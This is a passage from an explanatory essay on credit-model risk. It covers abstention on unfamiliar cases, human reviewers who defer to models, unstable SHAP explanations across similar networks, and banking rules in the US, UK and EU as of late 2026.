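*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of abstention methods, distinguishes two reasons to hold a case back. One is ambiguity, when the training data has many similar cases with mixed outcomes, and the other is novelty, when it has few or none. The cost rule above deals with ambiguity but can fail badly on novelty, because a model can give a very confident answer about a case unlike any in its training data.

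Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 and has a predicted default risk of 12%, which is high enough to send her application to review. Someone then types an extra zero, recording her income as $600,000. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000, the error raises her recorded income by nine standard deviations. In a logistic regression where each standard deviation of income lowers the log-odds of default by 0.5, her predicted risk falls to about 0.15%. This highly unusual record now looks like one of the safest, so the lender approves it without review.

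A limit on plausible incomes would catch this, but nobody can write a limit for every kind of odd record. Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compared tabular foundation models with other methods on 112 datasets. Developers train these models in advance on many tables, and the models can then make predictions from a new set of labelled examples without retraining. The foundation models ranked cases best, but boosted trees gave more dependable estimates of their own uncertainty.

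Detecting unfamiliar cases is hard because a lender wants to accept some kinds of novelty. A new loan broker's customers, for example, may look a little different from everyone in the lender's records without being unusual risks. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found that existing detectors often confuse this harmless novelty with cases of an unknown kind. On a dataset of gestures, one foundation model had a median confidence of 0.98 on known gestures from familiar sources and 0.51 on known gestures from new sources. On a kind of gesture missing from its examples, its confidence was 0.76. If a lender's model behaved this way, sending its least confident cases to review would hold back ordinary customers from new brokers while letting unknown kinds of case through.

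One remedy simulates unfamiliar cases by removing one group from the examples, such as all of one broker's customers, and scoring that group using the rest. Repeating this for other groups shows how ordinary cases from a new source tend to look. The method then compares each new case with that reference, using the model's confidence and several measures of distance from the examples.

Across 14 tables, this raised the average AUC for detecting unknown cases to 0.818. Confidence alone scored 0.566, little better than chance, and distance to the nearest examples scored 0.742. On six of the tables, random splits had made eight older detectors look 0.05 to 0.16 better than they were on new sources.

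The method does not yet solve a lender's problem. When set to catch 95% of the unknown cases, it also flagged about half of the ordinary ones. If a lender had 10,000 ordinary applications and each review cost $200, reviewing the flagged ones would cost about $1 million. The tests also counted a case as unknown when its category was missing from the examples, and every table had at least three categories. A default model has only two outcomes, and its examples are usually missing a type of borrower instead. The removed groups also all come from the past, so they can't show how ordinary applicants will look in a recession.

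### Reviewers who follow the model

Once Ben's file reaches a person, the outcome depends on whether that person is willing to disagree with the model. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, June 2026) reported concern among bank leaders about "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right. A reviewer who always agrees with the model is exactly as accurate as the model, so accuracy scores can hide this problem, just as they can hide the failure of a fraud model that flags nothing.

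The largest relevant experiment tested bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Members of the public first played a game in which each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to give back. Each banker then chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs and earned whatever one of the chosen borrowers had returned.

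Some bankers worked alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants what each AI took into account, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Across both professions, participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

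Inattention isn't the only plausible explanation for this. The bankers' pay depended on repayment, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' checks (92% against 85%), so following it may have earned them more. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Nobody made more than 12 choices, so the experiment can't show whether attention fades after months of mostly correct advice.

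People do better in a study closer to everyday debt work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make against debtors who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each creditor had met requirements such as proving that it owned the debt and that it had sued in time. AI assistance improved accuracy on most of the requirements. On the date of the last payment, unassisted reviewers were right 78% of the time, and assistance raised this by roughly ten percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than unassisted ones, and these are the errors a lender would want reviewers to catch.

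A written explanation may not protect against this. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from a classifier's verdict. Its reasons for doing so were coherent, but they created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. Slowing people down might help more. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that research by MIT and an Australian bank found that "beneficial friction" helps staff avoid relying too much on AI. For Ben's application, the lender could ask the reviewer to read his statements and record a decision before seeing the model's score.

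Poor reviewing changes which cases are worth reviewing at all. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of the people who will default and refuse 10% of those who would repay. The expected cost of a review rises from $200 to

$$200 + 0.4 \times 5{,}000p + 0.1 \times 500(1-p) = 250 + 1{,}950p.$$

Review is then the cheapest choice only for risks between 8.2% and 10.2%, rather than between 4% and 60%. Ben, whose risk is 8%, would be approved automatically. A lender that has never measured its reviewers' error rates can't know where its thresholds should be. It could estimate those rates by adding files with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers caught 30 of 40, their catch rate would be 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

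### Similar models with different explanations

Before any of this, the lender has to validate the model, partly because American law entitles Ben to the main reasons if the lender declines him. A Bank of England staff paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, suggests that those reasons could depend on an arbitrary setting. Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained many neural networks on the same records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, varying small details such as the networks' size, how quickly they learned, or the random seed that set their starting values.

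The researchers explained each network's predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, which is the average change an input makes to the prediction across every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no information, 20% given only a missed payment, 14% given only a high balance, and 30% given both. The missed payment adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 13. The high balance adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the 20-point rise from 10% to 30%.

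The networks were about equally accurate, at 78% to 80%, but their explanations differed. Whether the customer had paid on time in the latest month was the most important input in 34% of the better networks and the least important in another 34%. A customer's sex was the most important input in around a tenth of them. Logistic regression was similarly accurate and gave stable explanations.

| | Predictions | Explanations |
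|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two networks with the same settings | 73.9 | 52.8 |
| Change when the random seed differs | −8.3 | −3.9 |

The similarity scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Kumar and colleagues scaled predictions and explanations separately, setting 0 at the least similar pair of networks and 100 at the most similar. The two columns therefore have different units, so scores of 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations don't establish that predictions were more stable. The swings in the most important input are more convincing evidence.

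Even those results may exaggerate the problem for a good model. Since 77.9% of the customers didn't default, predicting that nobody would default is almost as accurate as the networks were. Networks that have learned little beyond the average default rate leave SHAP little to explain, and small differences between them could easily change how SHAP ranks the inputs. SHAP also only approximates Shapley values in large networks, so some of the disagreement may come from the method. Logistic regression is stable partly because its training problem normally has a single best solution, which every run finds.

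Lenders can still use the finding as an easy test by retraining the model with ten different seeds and comparing the explanations for Ben's result. If the explanations differ, the lender shouldn't present any one of them as the cause of its decision. Kumar and colleagues also warn of a moral hazard. A developer who can choose among equally accurate networks could pick one whose explanation doesn't mention sex, and a reviewer shown only that network would have no reason for concern.

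### The rules in December 2026

For 15 years, American banks managed these risks under guidance known as SR 11-7, which three federal regulators replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring was withdrawn at the same time. The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. But the OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

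The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers an ordinary default model but not a language model that reads applications. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that such tools are still subject to oversight, since banks' general duties to manage risk apply to them. The regulators announced that they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, such as a check that an applicant's age fits her years of employment.

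The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles cover how banks identify, govern, develop and independently validate models, and how they limit the damage when a model performs badly. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers, said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

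The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, and test for accuracy and robustness. The people who oversee a system will need to be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Borrowers like Ben will be able to ask what part the AI played in a decision. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

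European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by a machine. In its 2023 *Schufa* ruling, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, cites the case as one that established a link between fairness and human involvement.

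### Should the rules be more prescriptive?

Voluntary guidance leaves each bank to decide how much testing is worth the money, although a bad model also harms borrowers. A bank also can't tell whether its model shares a weakness with other banks' models. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict stock returns before the financial crisis and tested them during it. The proportion of other networks whose predictions were strongly correlated with a typical network's rose from 24% to 59%. Those were not credit models, but if lenders' models also became more alike in a crisis, many banks could make the same mistake at once, and only a regulator could compare the banks' models.

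The figure in the June 2026 report *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) comes from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks and so benefits if they feel unprepared. Supporters of stricter rules can also cite this figure, but a vendor's estimate is a weak basis for a law. A bank can stop using an ordinary credit model without a special switch, for example by returning to its previous scorecard. Lacking such a fallback is a bigger problem than lacking a switch, since reviewing 10,000 applications by hand at $200 each would cost $2 million a month.

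The best argument against detailed rules is that many of the obvious ones would require methods that don't work well. Suppose regulators capped the stability index at 0.25 by law. A lender with four equal score bands whose shares have moved to 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% has an index of 0.88. Merging the first band with the second and the third with the fourth would bring the index to zero, because each new band holds 50% both before and after the shift. A rule that a person must approve every loan would be similarly easy to satisfy, and Gaudeul's experiment with bankers suggests it might achieve little. Detailed rules also burden small banks most, and the OCC argues that a practice suited to one bank may not work at another.

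These objections are weaker against rules that require evidence of results. A regulator could ask every large lender how its model performed on loans made after the training data ended, how many planted errors its reviewers caught, and whether it has rehearsed running without the model. A lender could still choose a flattering test period, so the regulator would have to set the dates. These rules would not dictate which model to use, but they would make Ben's lender find out that its model gives him and Ana the same score.
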